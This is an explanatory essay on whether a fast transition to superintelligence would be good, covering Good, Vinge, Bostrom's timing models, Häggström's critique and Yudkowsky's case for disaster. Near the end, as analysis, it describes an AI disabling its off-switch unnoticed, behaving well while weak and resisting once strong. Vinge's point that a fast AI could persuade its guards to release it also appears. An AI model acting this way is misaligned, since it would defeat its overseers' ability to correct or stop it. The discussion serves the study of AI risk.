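# Would a fast transition to posthuman intelligence be good? Outcomes by way of AI, biotechnology, neurotechnology and nanotechnology

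## What a fast transition to posthuman intelligence would be

A posthuman intelligence is any mind, whether artificial, emulated or biologically enhanced, whose general abilities far exceed those of present humans. A fast transition is a change from human-level to posthuman intelligence that takes days to a few years, not decades. Writers have discussed the prospect since the 1960s, usually with artificial intelligence (AI) in mind, but genetic selection, brain implants and computer models of particular people's brains might also lead to posthuman intelligence. Some writers think a fast transition would be the best thing that could happen to people now alive, because it might end disease and ageing in time to help them. Others expect it to kill everyone, and many people doubt that it can happen at all.

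### Good's argument for an intelligence explosion

In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good published *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. Most of the paper is about meaning, recall and how assemblies of brain cells might store them, but readers remember it for an argument a few sentences long.

Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine would design better machines than people can. If people had designed the first one, it could therefore design a successor more capable than itself, and the successor could do the same. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" and concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile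 enough to tell them how to keep it under control. His paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early.

The argument does not require the machine to be conscious. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) point out that a chess program already pursues a goal effectively without any inner life that anyone knows of. The argument does require the gains to stay the same size, which Good left unstated. Suppose the first redesign adds 10 points on some scale of ability and each later one adds half as much as the one before. The machine would improve forever but never gain more than 20 points in total. Good's premises also don't specify how long each round of redesign takes. A participant in an online study group on the subject (*SRG 4*) replaced "machine" with "person" in the argument, and it reads just as well. An ultraintelligent person could produce still cleverer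 people, but each round would take about as long as a child takes to grow up.

### Vinge's singularity

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, gave the idea its popular name, the "singularity". *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge 1993), a paper for a NASA-sponsored symposium, forecast that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years. Vinge said he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. He used "singularity" to mean the point at which existing models of the world stop working because minds greater than ours are driving events. Ray Kurzweil later extrapolated exponential trends in technology to a singularity before the middle of this century. Vinge considered such trends secondary because he thought that, without superhuman minds, faster technology would only produce a glut of riches that nobody properly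 absorbed.

Good had written about machines, but Vinge named four ways in which superhuman intelligence might arise: computers could become superhumanly intelligent, large computer networks and their users could "wake up" as a single entity, interfaces could link people and computers so closely that the users count as superhuman, or biology could improve the human intellect directly. He thought that enhancing human intelligence, which he called intelligence amplification, was probably much easier than building a mind from scratch. He had also hoped it would be safer, but by the end of the paper he was no longer sure.

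Vinge also distinguished two kinds of superhuman mind. A mind like ours running a million times faster would be weakly superhuman, while a strongly superhuman mind would differ in quality. To illustrate the difference, he suggested that a thousand years of dog thoughts, however fast they ran, might never add up to one human insight. He thought even a weakly superhuman mind would be hard to confine, because thinking a million times faster than its guards would give it years to work out how to persuade them to release it. He therefore rejected Good's proviso about docility, writing that such a machine would no more be humankind's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits.

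### Five routes

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* lists five routes to superintelligence. *Superintelligence Reading Group 3* and *SRG 4*, two instalments of a study guide to the book, cover them in the same order.

The first route is AI. Engineers would build a system that learns, forms concepts and copes with uncertainty. They might borrow a few principles from the brain (neuromorphic AI), imitate evolution on a computer, or start with a "seed AI", a modest program that can improve its own architecture. According to *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), many of the largest AI organisations now treat human-level AI as a target for the next decade. The report describes four ways to go beyond that level: more computing power, new methods, large collectives of AI agents, and AI that improves AI, which is the only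 one Good's argument concerns.

Whole brain emulation would copy a particular person. Technicians would freeze or vitrify a brain, cut it into thin slices and image them with arrays of microscopes. Software would trace the connections between neurons and combine that map with models of how each type of neuron behaves. The resulting emulation would run on a large computer. Bostrom (2014) says in *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen* that this needs very sophisticated technology but no deep theoretical breakthrough.

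Biological enhancement would raise the abilities of living humans or their children. The strongest version is genetic. Parents would choose among embryos made by in vitro fertilisation based on their genomes. Laboratories might one day run many rounds of selection within one human generation, or correct the small harmful mutations that everybody carries. Bostrom thought such methods might produce a population whose average member was cleverer than anyone who has yet lived.

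A brain-computer interface reads signals from a living brain, sends signals to it, or both. Good enough implants might give a person perfect recall and instant arithmetic, or let them hand over part of their thinking to a machine. Bostrom doubted that implants would lead to superintelligence, partly because eyes and ears already carry information into the brain well.

The last route is through networks and organisations. Better communication, incentives and tools for pooling knowledge make groups of people more capable than their members, and a group might in principle become superintelligent even if none of its members were. The internet is the network most often suggested as a candidate for this.

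Bostrom concluded that superintelligence is more likely to arrive because there are several routes to it, and that most of them eventually lead to machine superintelligence. A participant in the study group objected that organisations and biological brains have limits, which leaves only the digital routes, and that the routes are not independent. The second objection is serious for anyone who wants to choose among the routes.

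### Nanotechnology, convergence and coupling

Molecular nanotechnology, a proposed way to build products by placing atoms or molecules precisely, appears in most discussions of the singularity. It is not one of Bostrom's five routes, because a machine that places atoms is a factory and need not think. It could still shorten several of the routes by making denser computers, finer instruments for scanning brains, and devices small enough to work inside them. It would also be dangerous even without superintelligence. Bostrom wrote in *The Future of Humanity* (2009) that it might yield weapons more destructive than thermonuclear bombs or biological agents, and also stronger medical protection than biotechnology can offer. A superintelligence might be what finally develops it.

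The best-known official statement of the idea that these fields speed one another up is *Converging Technologies for Improving Human Performance*, a 2002 United States report edited by Mihail Roco and William Sims Bainbridge of the National Science Foundation. Its central claim was that nanotechnology, biotechnology, information technology and cognitive science were converging because researchers in all four could increasingly work at the nanoscale, where a tool made for one field serves the rest. Its theme was improving human performance, not replacing humans. Vinge had already noticed part of the pattern. Three of his four routes depended on progress in computer hardware, and an annotated reprint of his essay adds that the biological route does too, indirectly.

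Technology coupling, the narrower and more useful idea, means that progress on one technology also brings another closer. For example, mobile phone makers wanted small cameras, light batteries and cheap motion sensors. Once factories made these by the million, hobby drones became affordable, though hardly anyone had bought a phone for that purpose.

Bostrom's main example of how work on one technology can hasten another is brain emulation. Researchers who scan brains to copy a person will learn how brains compute long before they can copy anyone, and he expected that knowledge to lead to neuromorphic AI first. Funding emulation because it seems safer than AI may therefore produce AI that its builders understand poorly. Enhancing humans would also bring machine intelligence nearer, because cleverer people would make faster progress in computer science. Bostrom still favoured enhancing humans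 first, because more competent people would then oversee the transition. Such links complicate differential technological development, the policy of speeding up protective technologies and slowing dangerous ones.

### How fast is fast

Many writers distinguish between hard and soft takeoffs. *Plan B for Strong AI* (Bess, 2020) describes a hard takeoff as a swift and radical jump from human-level AI to superintelligence, and a soft takeoff as slower and more incremental. Bostrom's book has three categories. *Superintelligence 6*, from the same study guide, gives their durations as minutes to days for a fast takeoff, months or years for a moderate one, and decades or centuries for a slow one. "Fast transition" here covers both his fast and moderate cases, up to a few years.

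He explained the differences with a simple formula:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the effort that goes into improving the system, weighted by its quality. Recalcitrance is how strongly the system resists improvement. At first people supply the effort. After a point that Bostrom called the crossover, the system supplies most of it, so optimisation power grows with the system's intelligence. Growth then depends on recalcitrance. If recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence *I* grows in proportion to its level (d*I*/d*t* = *kI*), which is exponential growth with a fixed doubling time. If recalcitrance rises as fast as intelligence, the two cancel and intelligence grows by the same amount each year. If recalcitrance falls as intelligence rises, so that d*I*/d*t* = *kI*², the doubling time keeps shrinking and the equation reaches infinity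 at a finite date. Genewein and colleagues note that only this last kind of growth, called hyperbolic, contains a mathematical singularity. They add that in finite natural systems friction normally bends the curve into an S well before that date, and that nobody knows where the bend would come for AI research.

Crossover may be harder to reach than it sounds. *Superintelligence 6* uses Google as an example. Suppose Google's engineers make web searches 10 per cent faster, and its staff spend about 0.5 per cent of their working hours searching. The company saves 0.05 per cent of its time, so its next improvement arrives 1.0005 times as fast, which is a weak feedback loop. *Superintelligence 6* finds Bostrom's case for a fast or moderate takeoff too thin on this point, because it doesn't estimate how much effort an AI project would attract or how close crossover is.

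Speed matters mainly because it determines what people can do while the transition is under way. In a slow transition they can do most of what they normally do about a new technology, such as passing laws, amending them when they fail, negotiating treaties and training a generation of specialists. A moderate transition leaves time for little more than emergency measures. An AI safety FAQ, *Why might we expect a moderate AI takeoff?*, illustrates the difference with invented dates. In its slow scenario, it takes fifty years to get from human-level machines to a machine as intelligent as Einstein. In its moderate scenario, computers match an average human in 2054 and Einstein in 2055, and by 2060 they are as far beyond Einstein as he was beyond the least intelligent humans. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* warns that on such timescales institutions will have no room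 for extended deliberation or trial and error. In a fast transition, which takes hours or days, people can do only what they have prepared beforehand.

Software can in principle improve within hours, but genetic enhancement has to wait for children to mature, so biology alone could hardly produce a fast transition. Genetically enhanced people could, however, go on to bring about a fast transition by another route.

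### Kinds of outcome

Writers often describe a singularity as "positive" or "negative". The Singularity Institute, an early research group on AI risk, said it aimed to make the consequences of an intelligence explosion good rather than bad. "Positive" and "negative" each cover several quite different futures.

| Outcome | What it means | Usual label |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction | No humans remain | Negative |
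| Survival without control | People live on, but other minds decide what happens | Disputed |
| Permanent bad rule | A person, a group or a machine holds lasting power and uses it badly | Negative |
| Stagnation | Humanity survives but stays far below what it might have become | Negative if permanent, though some would settle for it |
| Flourishing | People, or successors they would welcome, live far better than anyone does now | Positive |

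The second row, in which minds like ours survive without control, is the hardest to judge because it includes both good and bad futures. In Vinge's brightest future, greater minds treat unaltered humans well, and the humans may still appear to be the masters. In one of his darkest, human-level minds are components of larger ones, and some do nothing but signal processing.

Bad rule and stagnation would differ from the ordinary troubles of history in being permanent. In the past, when one country adopted policies that stopped its growth, others overtook it and could invade it or force it to reform. Bostrom uses the word singleton for a world order with only one independent agent at the highest level. A singleton could end wars and arms races, but it would have no outside competitor to force it to correct its mistakes, and new means of surveillance might also protect it from revolt. Stagnation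 could also happen without a ruler. Vinge imagined computer hardware levelling off before any machine reached superhuman intelligence, and he thought people would remember the period as a golden age and as the end of progress.

Existential catastrophe means human extinction or any permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Bostrom's 2009 definition refers instead to "Earth-originating intelligent life". If machines replaced every human and built a splendid civilisation, humanity would be extinct but intelligent life from Earth would survive. Some writers would count that future as flourishing. Vinge suspected that the classical frame of good and evil would not fit the new era, because it presupposes separate, unchanging minds.

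### Step risk and state risk

A transition can be dangerous, and so can waiting for it. Driving on a worn tyre carries a state risk, which accumulates for as long as the driver keeps using the tyre. Stopping on the hard shoulder to change the wheel carries a step risk, which the driver takes once, regardless of how far they have already driven.

State risks accumulate over time, so a danger with a 0.1 per cent chance of destroying civilisation in any given year has roughly a 10 per cent chance of doing so within a century. Nuclear war and engineered pandemics are state risks. The arrival of superintelligence is mainly a step risk, and if it went well it might end many of the state risks. Delay reduces a step risk only if people use the time to prepare. Judged by the danger of catastrophe alone, waiting another year is worthwhile when that year's preparation lowers the step risk by more than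 the year adds in state risk.

### Three questions

The first question is whether improvements in intelligence would compound, how quickly, and whether anybody would still be in control at the end. This is a question of fact, though nobody can yet test it by experiment. The second question is which route the transition would take. A judgement about AI does not carry over to embryo selection, and because the routes are coupled, a society may set out on one and arrive by another.

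The last question is for whom the outcome would be good, and people who agree on the facts can still disagree about this. If a thirty-year delay would cut the chance of existential catastrophe from 10 per cent to 5, someone who counts only people alive today may well refuse it, because many of them would die of old age in the meantime. Someone who counts everyone who might ever live would accept a far longer delay.

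## The case for going fast

People who want a fast transition usually begin with the deaths that will happen without one. Disease, ageing and other misfortunes kill about 170,000 people every day (Bostrom 2026, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*), and on present trends they will eventually kill everyone now alive. If superintelligence could prevent most of those deaths, a one-year delay would mean tens of millions more deaths. Ray Kurzweil and Dario Amodei have made the best-known claims about the benefits, and Bostrom has tried to work out how much risk those benefits would justify.

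### What Kurzweil and Amodei expect

Kurzweil, an American inventor, expects people to merge with machines. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) he forecast that devices about the size of blood cells would travel through the brain's capillaries and connect its neurons to computers. The biological part of a person's thinking would stay roughly as it is, while the artificial part would grow exponentially until it did nearly all of the thinking. He put the singularity in 2045 and thought that afterwards there would be no clear line between human and machine. On this view people have no rival species to fear, because they will become the superintelligent beings themselves. This requires brain-computer interfaces to improve as quickly as stand-alone AI, and Bostrom doubted in 2014 that they would.

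Amodei runs Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models. His 2024 essay "Machines of Loving Grace" is about AI that is more capable than a Nobel prizewinner in most fields and runs as millions of copies, which he calls a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". In *Full speed ahead!*, a critical reply to both Amodei and Bostrom, Häggström calls the essay inspired and describes its central idea as compressing a century of scientific progress into a decade. For biology and medicine, Amodei estimated 50 to 100 years of progress in five to ten years. He thought this might reliably prevent or treat almost all natural infectious disease, eliminate most cancer, cure most genetic disease, prevent Alzheimer's and double the human lifespan.

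He also explained why he didn't expect more than a tenfold speedup. Many experiments take a fixed time however clever the experimenter is, because cells and animals grow at their own pace. Some questions lack data, and extra intelligence can't make up for that. Some systems are too chaotic to predict far ahead. Laws, clinical trials and people's reluctance to change their habits slow the use of discoveries, and the laws of physics set outer limits. Amodei thought intelligence would find ways round some of these obstacles over time, but he rejected the idea that powerful AI would transform the world in seconds or days. His factor of ten is an informed guess, since nobody has measured how much faster biology would progress with unlimited expert labour.

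### Launch now or never

A hurried launch might kill the people it was meant to save, so neither forecast shows that sooner is better. Bostrom compares the choice to heart surgery. A patient with advanced coronary disease faces a small risk of death every day without surgery. The risk is much larger on the day of the operation, but a successful one adds years of healthy life. He thinks this comparison fits better than the common one with Russian roulette, in which a person who declines to play is safe.

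His simplest model assumes that a person faces the same chance of dying every year. Remaining life expectancy is then one divided by that chance, so a yearly death rate of 1 in 40 gives 40 years. The model uses five quantities:

- *m*₀ is the yearly death rate without superintelligence.
- *m*₁ is the yearly death rate after a successful launch.
- *q*₀ is the quality of a year of life before the launch.
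- *q*₁ is the quality of a year of life after a successful launch.
- *x* is the probability that the launch kills everyone immediately.

Someone who never sees a launch can expect *q*₀/*m*₀ years, adjusted for quality. With an immediate launch they can expect *q*₁/*m*₁ such years if it succeeds and none if it fails, which averages (1 − *x*)·*q*₁/*m*₁. Launching is better when the second amount exceeds the first:

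(1 − *x*)·*q*₁/*m*₁ > *q*₀/*m*₀

Rearranging gives the rule

*x* < 1 − (*q*₀·*m*₁)/(*q*₁·*m*₀)

Bostrom assumes that people would live 40 more years on average without superintelligence, roughly the difference between global life expectancy at birth, about 73, and the median age, a little over 30. He supposes that after a successful launch, medicine would keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy person in their early twenties in a rich country. That rate is about 0.07 per cent a year, which gives around 1,400 more years. If life becomes longer but no better, *q*₀ and *q*₁ cancel, and launching lengthens the average life unless the chance of annihilation is above a threshold of 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97 per cent.

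The threshold is much lower if the gain is small. If superintelligence added only 20 years, for a total of 60 instead of 40, the threshold would be 1 − 40/60, or about 33 per cent. It would rise to 67 per cent if all 60 years were twice as good as present ones.

A comparison between now and never leaves out the option most people would choose, which is to wait until the risk is lower.

### How long to wait

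Bostrom's next model lets the risk fall as safety research advances. Let *p*₀ be the probability of catastrophe if the launch happened today, and let *s* be the rate at which research reduces it. After *t* years the risk is *p* = *p*₀·e^(−*st*), and the expected number of years of life is

*E*(*t*) = (1 − e^(−*m*₀*t*))/*m*₀ + e^(−*m*₀*t*)·(1 − *p*₀·e^(−*st*))/*m*₁

The first term is the number of ordinary years before the launch. The second is the chance of surviving until the launch, times the chance that the launch succeeds, times the length of life afterwards.

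To find the best date, consider what a little more waiting does. It adds ordinary life at the rate of one year per year. It also lowers the risk at the rate *s·p*, and success is worth 1/*m*₁ years. Against that, the person may die while waiting, at the rate *m*₀, and lose a prospect worth (1 − *p*)/*m*₁ years. At the best launch date the gains and the loss are equal:

1 + *s·p*/*m*₁ = *m*₀(1 − *p*)/*m*₁

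Solving for *p* gives

*p* = (*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*m*₀ + *s*)

Waiting lengthens the average life if the risk is above this level; otherwise, launching does. When research makes no progress, *s* is zero and the formula gives 97 per cent, as the now-or-never rule does.

In an example calculated for this report, the initial risk is 50 per cent and falls at a rate of 10 per cent a year. The launch level is (0.025 − 0.0007)/(0.025 + 0.10), or about 19 per cent, and the risk reaches it after about nine and a half years. Waiting that long raises life expectancy from 700 years to about 900. It also raises a person's chance of living to see a successful launch from 50 per cent to about 64 per cent, even though about a fifth of people in the model die during the wait.

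The result agrees with the formula in Appendix A of Bostrom's paper. His table gives a slightly shorter delay of 9.4 years because he defines a 10 per cent rate as a cut of one tenth each year, which is a continuous rate of 0.105.

The wait is longest at intermediate rates of progress. With an initial risk of 50 per cent, the best choice in the table from Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* is to launch immediately if research removes 1 per cent of the remaining risk each year, because people would die faster than the danger shrank. If research removes 90 per cent a year, the best delay is 1.7 years. An initial risk of 20 per cent that falls by 10 per cent a year justifies a delay of only eight months. For an initial risk of 95 per cent and progress of 1 per cent a year, the table wrongly gives 14.3 years instead of the formula's 31.4, as a commenter pointed out on the forum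 LessWrong, where Bostrom also posted the paper.

### Discounting, better lives and caution

Few people value a year of life in the thirtieth century as highly as next year, so Bostrom discounts future years, usually at 3 per cent a year. At that rate, a life expectancy of 1,400 years is worth about 33 years today, and one of 40 years is worth about 18. Discounting lowers the now-or-never threshold from 97 per cent to about 44 per cent.

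He then assumes that life after the launch is twice as good as life before it, which favours an earlier date. But even an infinitely good future would not always justify launching at once, because a better future also gives people more reason to avoid losing it. With a 3 per cent discount rate and risk falling by 10 per cent a year, people should still wait if the risk is above about 34 per cent.

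Finally, Bostrom allows for risk aversion. Most people would refuse a coin toss that either doubled their remaining years or killed them immediately. He represents this with a formula in which doubling a life makes it about 1.7 times as valuable, a figure he takes from studies in health economics. Under that formula, a person would accept the bet only if the chance of winning were at least about 60 per cent.

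The table shows the best delay in three cases as Bostrom adds these assumptions one after another.

| Assumptions | 20% risk, falling 10% a year | 50% risk, falling 10% a year | 50% risk, falling 1% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life only | 8 months | 9.4 years | None |
| Adding a 3% discount rate | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 29.1 years |
| Adding life twice as good after launch | None | 6.7 years | None |
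| Adding risk aversion | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 4.4 years |

The middle column changes little, and Bostrom is right that his extra assumptions don't overturn the result there. In the last column, the delay rises from zero to 29 years and then returns to zero. When safety research is slow, the answer depends heavily on how much people care about the distant future and how good they expect it to be, which are not technical questions.

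The recommended launches are also still dangerous. With all the assumptions in place, the launch carries a 21 per cent risk of killing everyone in the middle case and a 48 per cent risk in the last.

### A short pause near the end

Safety research may progress unevenly. Until artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists, meaning AI with roughly human abilities in every domain, safety researchers must work on weaker systems and guess which of their methods will work on AGI. Once it exists, they can study it directly, test it in confinement and use it to help with the research. Bostrom expects a burst of progress at that point, followed by diminishing returns.

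In one of his scenarios, AGI is available but nobody has deployed it. Research reduces the risk at a rate of 70 per cent a year for about four months, then 25 per cent for a year, 5 per cent for five years, and 2 per cent indefinitely after that. The best pause before deployment is 3.6 months if the initial risk is 5 per cent, 1.3 years if it is 20 or 50 per cent, and 6.3 years if it is 80 per cent. Each of these pauses ends when a phase of faster progress ends. A pause of 1.3 years roughly halves the risk, so a system with an initial risk of 50 per cent would go into use with a risk of about 26 per cent.

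If decision-makers can also control how quickly AGI arrives, Bostrom often finds that they should speed it up and use some of the time saved for the pause, a policy he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In a scenario where AGI would normally take another five years and research would reduce the risk by 5 per cent a year in the meantime, an initial risk of 50 per cent justifies reaching AGI immediately and pausing for 1.3 years, so the launch comes 3.7 years ahead of schedule. If the initial risk is 80 per cent, the launch comes 2.2 years behind schedule.

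This advice depends on the burst of safety progress. Bostrom gives plausible reasons to expect one, but he chose the rates himself, without measurements to support them. The advice also requires that somebody be able to pause once AGI exists. He acknowledges that competition would make this hard, and that a badly designed pause might do more harm than good.

In another version, nobody knows how dangerous the system is. Its risk might be any of seven values from 1 to 99 per cent, all equally likely at the start. Researchers run a test each time their work has cut the risk by another fifth, and a system with a 30 per cent chance of causing catastrophe has a 30 per cent chance of failing the test. Such tests can expose a very dangerous system, but they can't reliably distinguish a 10 per cent risk from a 20 per cent one.

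Testing replaces a fixed launch date with a rule to launch early if the results are good and wait if they are bad. In the scenario with AGI already available, testing moves the average launch from 3.9 years to about 5 and lowers the average risk at launch from 22.9 per cent to 20.6. If the five-year phase brings progress of 10 per cent a year, however, testing brings the average launch forward from 6.3 years to 4.2 and raises the average risk from 15.4 per cent to 16.9. People are better off in both cases by Bostrom's measure, because they avoid waiting for systems that were fairly safe all along. The benefit disappears if a company launches regardless of the results.

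### Who should be in a hurry

All these figures are for an average person with 40 years left to live. Bostrom points out that the best launch date differs from person to person, and that the old and the sick should usually want an earlier one than the young and healthy.

His formula can give two people very different best launch dates. In the earlier example, the risk starts at 50 per cent and falls at 10 per cent a year. Someone with a life expectancy of ten years does best if the launch happens within a month, at a risk of almost 50 per cent. Someone with 60 years left does best by waiting 13 years, until the risk is about 14 per cent, but the first person has only about a 27 per cent chance of living that long. No single date is best for both, so whoever sets it is choosing whose life to put at greater risk.

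People whose lives are going badly, such as the poor and the miserable, also have less to lose from a failed launch and more to gain from a successful one. Many policy analysts give extra weight to benefits for the worst off, a position called prioritarianism, which favors an earlier launch. Bostrom argues that people in poor countries still have fewer years left on average than people in rich ones, although their younger populations narrow the gap.

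Bostrom considers the view that a person who reaches about 70 has had a full life and gains little from more years. If that is right, the best launch date would be considerably later, because the old would gain little from a launch while the young might lose the decades they could normally expect. Bostrom thinks this view confuses age with the illness and loneliness that often accompany it. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over in which more than two thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health.

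Bostrom's finding concerns only self-interest. A grandmother may prefer to wait for her grandchildren's sake, while they may want to hurry for hers. Bostrom thinks such concerns for others roughly cancel out.

### Does the 1,400-year figure matter?

One commenter on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* complained that the figure of 1,400 years was arbitrary and that a million or a billion would have led to an immediate launch in almost every case. Bostrom agreed that he had chosen it "somewhat arbitrarily", to illustrate the point. The second claim is mistaken. If life after a launch were endless, *m*₁ would be zero, and the launch level in the worked example would rise only from 19.4 per cent to 20. The delay would still be about nine years, because a longer life increases the loss from a failed launch as well as from a death during the wait.

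Lowering the assumed life expectancy changes the result much more. If success brought a life expectancy of 100 years, the same example would give a wait of about 14 years and a launch at 12 per cent risk. With 60 years, the wait would be about 20 years and the risk under 7 per cent. The case for hurrying therefore depends on superintelligence slowing ageing a great deal, but not on anyone living for a thousand years.

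Amodei's limits would not change much either. Bostrom's model assumes the death rate falls on the day of the launch, whereas real treatments would need trials and factories. If the treatments took ten years to arrive, life expectancy after a successful launch would be about 1,100 years, and the best launch date would hardly change.

The assumed death rate before the launch is less reliable. A constant rate of 2.5 per cent a year gives the right average lifespan but puts too many deaths in the near future. The current rate is about 0.76 per cent a year (170,000 deaths a day in a population of 8.2 billion), because most people now alive will die decades from now. If that lower rate held throughout, the best delay in the worked example would be about 21 years, with a launch at roughly 6 per cent risk. The rate will rise as today's population ages, so a better estimate of the best delay would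 be between nine and 21 years. This correction weakens the case for haste more than any dispute about the 1,400-year figure does.

The average also does not show who would get the treatments. If only one person in ten received them, average life expectancy after a successful launch would be 176 years and the now-or-never threshold would still be about 77 per cent, but the other nine would be risking their lives with no benefit to themselves.

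### Longer lives without superintelligence

Several commenters thought Bostrom had neglected other ways of extending life. His case for speed assumes that people will keep dying at today's rates unless superintelligence arrives. If ordinary medicine or narrower AI slowed ageing first, far fewer people would die during the wait. In the simple formula, the launch level falls to zero when *m*₀ equals *m*₁. People who already had very long lives would have no reason to risk them for more years, though they might still take some risk for better years.

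Bostrom examines this possibility by supposing that the death rate falls to 1 in 1,400 as soon as AGI becomes available, before anyone deploys it. In the scenario described above, with an initial risk of 50 per cent, the best pause grows from 1.3 years to 6.3. If the discount rate is also halved to 1.5 per cent, it grows to 14.9 years. He adds that even before a treatment was ready, people might reasonably postpone AGI for 50 years if they became confident that medicine would cut the rate of age-related decline by 90 per cent within five years.

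Commenters objected that Bostrom never estimates how likely advances in longevity medicine are. This is a real gap in his argument, because he says such advances could change the best date considerably, yet he in effect sets their probability to zero in his main tables. Bostrom replied that they would be a good way to lengthen the best delay, but that progress so far had been slow. He thought AI short of superintelligence might speed it up, and he took this as another reason to pause late in the process. One commenter also suggested preserving the brains of people who die during the wait. Bostrom thought there was some chance that existing methods already work, but almost nobody uses them.

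Amodei's forecast can support either side. If the AI he describes is safe enough to use for medical research, it could deliver much of the longevity benefit and make superintelligence less urgent. If it is already dangerous enough to count as the launch of superintelligence, its medical gains are among the benefits of launching, and Bostrom's original calculation applies.

### Häggström's reply

In his reply to Bostrom, the mathematician Olle Häggström agrees that the prospects for radical life extension look excellent if somebody builds an aligned superintelligence. But he objects to what Bostrom counts as a benefit, and to how politicians and company heads might use the result.

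Häggström argues that Bostrom measures people's well-being and mostly ignores their preferences. He suggests that ordinary people, if asked what chance of everyone being killed in 2030 they would accept in return for living to 1,000, would not answer 95 per cent, or even 1 per cent, but would think the question crazy. A defender of Bostrom's model could answer that these people misjudge their own interests, but Häggström calls that paternalism and rejects it when it would justify a 95 per cent chance that everyone dies. He adds that the world's people should consent before anyone takes such a step. He has no survey to support his guess about ordinary people, and they might answer differently if the question began with the certainty of death. But his guess fits the fact that few people organise their lives around reaching an extreme age.

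In Bostrom's model that counts only years of life, launching immediately at a 95 per cent risk is best only if safety research makes no progress. With a 3 per cent discount rate, it is best never to launch, even in that case.

Häggström also complains that Bostrom can publish a striking conclusion and then answer any objection by saying that he was only exploring one point of view. Häggström thinks scholars are responsible for what they choose to study first, especially when time may be short. He worries most about readers such as Amodei. He regards Amodei's later essay *The Adolescence of Technology* as accelerationist too, because Amodei lists many ways AI could go terribly wrong and still insists on pressing ahead.

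Bostrom says that *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* takes a person-affecting view, which judges outcomes by the interests of people who already exist, and that it doesn't support any particular policy. In the discussion of the paper, he added that he wouldn't argue that this view is correct or that he would endorse it all things considered. He thinks it is worth working out separately because it might be one part of a more complicated ethics. When a commenter objected that the model treats a 97 per cent chance of extinction the same as the certain death of 97 per cent of humanity, he answered that the threshold shows only when life expectancy rises. He said that calling such a risk "acceptable" could be highly misleading, though the paper's tables of thresholds are titled "Acceptable AI-risk".

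Its wording also differs between copies elsewhere. The copy on Bostrom's website says it becomes "clear" that people's life expectancy is higher if superintelligence comes reasonably soon, while the LessWrong copy says "plausible". "Plausible" is the better word because the conclusion depends so much on the assumed rates.

Another commenter tested how strongly the model supports an early launch. With a 20 per cent risk that falls by 10 per cent a year, the best time to launch is after eight months, which gives a life expectancy of 1,120 years. Someone willing to give up a tenth of that for the sake of future generations would wait 11 years and still have a life expectancy of about 1,000. Similarly, in the worked example, waiting 20 years instead of nine and a half lowers life expectancy by about a tenth and cuts the risk of killing everyone from 19 per cent to 7.

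## The case that a fast AI transition would be a disaster

Bostrom's calculations take a probability of catastrophe as given. People who think this probability is very high for AI mostly rely on an argument by Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Yudkowsky (2006) set out much of it in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, a chapter for a book published in 2008. He and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, later wrote a version for general readers, *If anyone builds it, everyone dies* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2025). They expect superintelligent machines to beat humanity as easily as chess programs beat the best human players.

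The argument has four premises. A machine can be very capable and still have bad goals. Most goals give a machine reasons to gain resources and to stop people switching it off. Training does not reliably produce the goals that developers intend. Finally, people may be unable to correct even the first failure of a machine strong enough to overpower them.

### Ability and motive

Yudkowsky's "Giant Cheesecake Fallacy" is the mistake of assuming that an AI would do something because it could. In his example, someone reasons that a superintelligence could bake cheesecakes the size of cities and concludes that the future will be full of them, without giving a reason why the machine would want to bake them. He finds the same mistake in the claim that AI will kill everyone because it could, and in the claim that people should build AI because it could cure diseases. Kurzweil's and Amodei's forecasts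 therefore also need an argument that the machines would use their abilities to benefit people.

Bostrom calls the first premise the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. Yudkowsky supports it with an argument from biology. If a trait needs ten genes and each is present in half the population, only one individual in 1,024 would have all ten, so natural selection can't build complex traits out of genes that most members of a species lack. Complex traits such as the basic human emotions are therefore nearly universal among people, and people come to expect them in any mind. An AI need not have them, and Yudkowsky says two AI designs might have less in common with each other than a person has with a petunia.

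Some critics accept that AIs are not "automatically nice". The economist Bryan Caplan (2016) agreed with this in his point-by-point reply to a list of Yudkowsky's premises. The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon object to how the argument uses the word "intelligence". In *Existential Risk from AI and Orthogonality* (2021), they argue that a machine able to outwit humanity would need general intelligence, which includes the ability to reflect on its own goals. They find the orthogonality thesis plausible only for a narrower skill at finding means to a given end.

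Yudkowsky's chapter partly answers Müller and Cannon's objection. He would refuse a pill that made him enjoy murder, because he judges the pill by the values he has now. A machine that could rewrite its goals would likewise judge the change by its existing goals, and reflection need not make those goals kinder. The objection succeeds only if there are moral truths that would move any sufficiently thoughtful mind, and philosophers have disputed for centuries whether there are. But the premise that a highly intelligent machine could have almost any goal is only a claim about what is possible. Companies train present AI systems on human writing, so they don't pick at random from all possible minds.

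### Why many goals lead to the same behaviour

The second premise, which Bostrom calls instrumental convergence, is that machines with very different goals would have reason to take some of the same intermediate steps. Suppose a machine has a 90 per cent chance of finishing a task if it keeps running, but there is a 10 per cent chance that its operators will switch it off first. Its overall chance of success is 81 per cent, which rises to 90 per cent if it disables the switch without anyone noticing. The figures are the same whether the task is curing a disease or making paper clips.

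This reason to resist depends on how strong the machine is. If the operators would catch the machine one time in five and shut it down, trying to disable the switch would lower its chance of success to 72 per cent. A machine that cared only about its task would leave the switch alone while it was weak and disable it once it was strong enough. People who accept the argument are therefore not much reassured when weak systems behave well.

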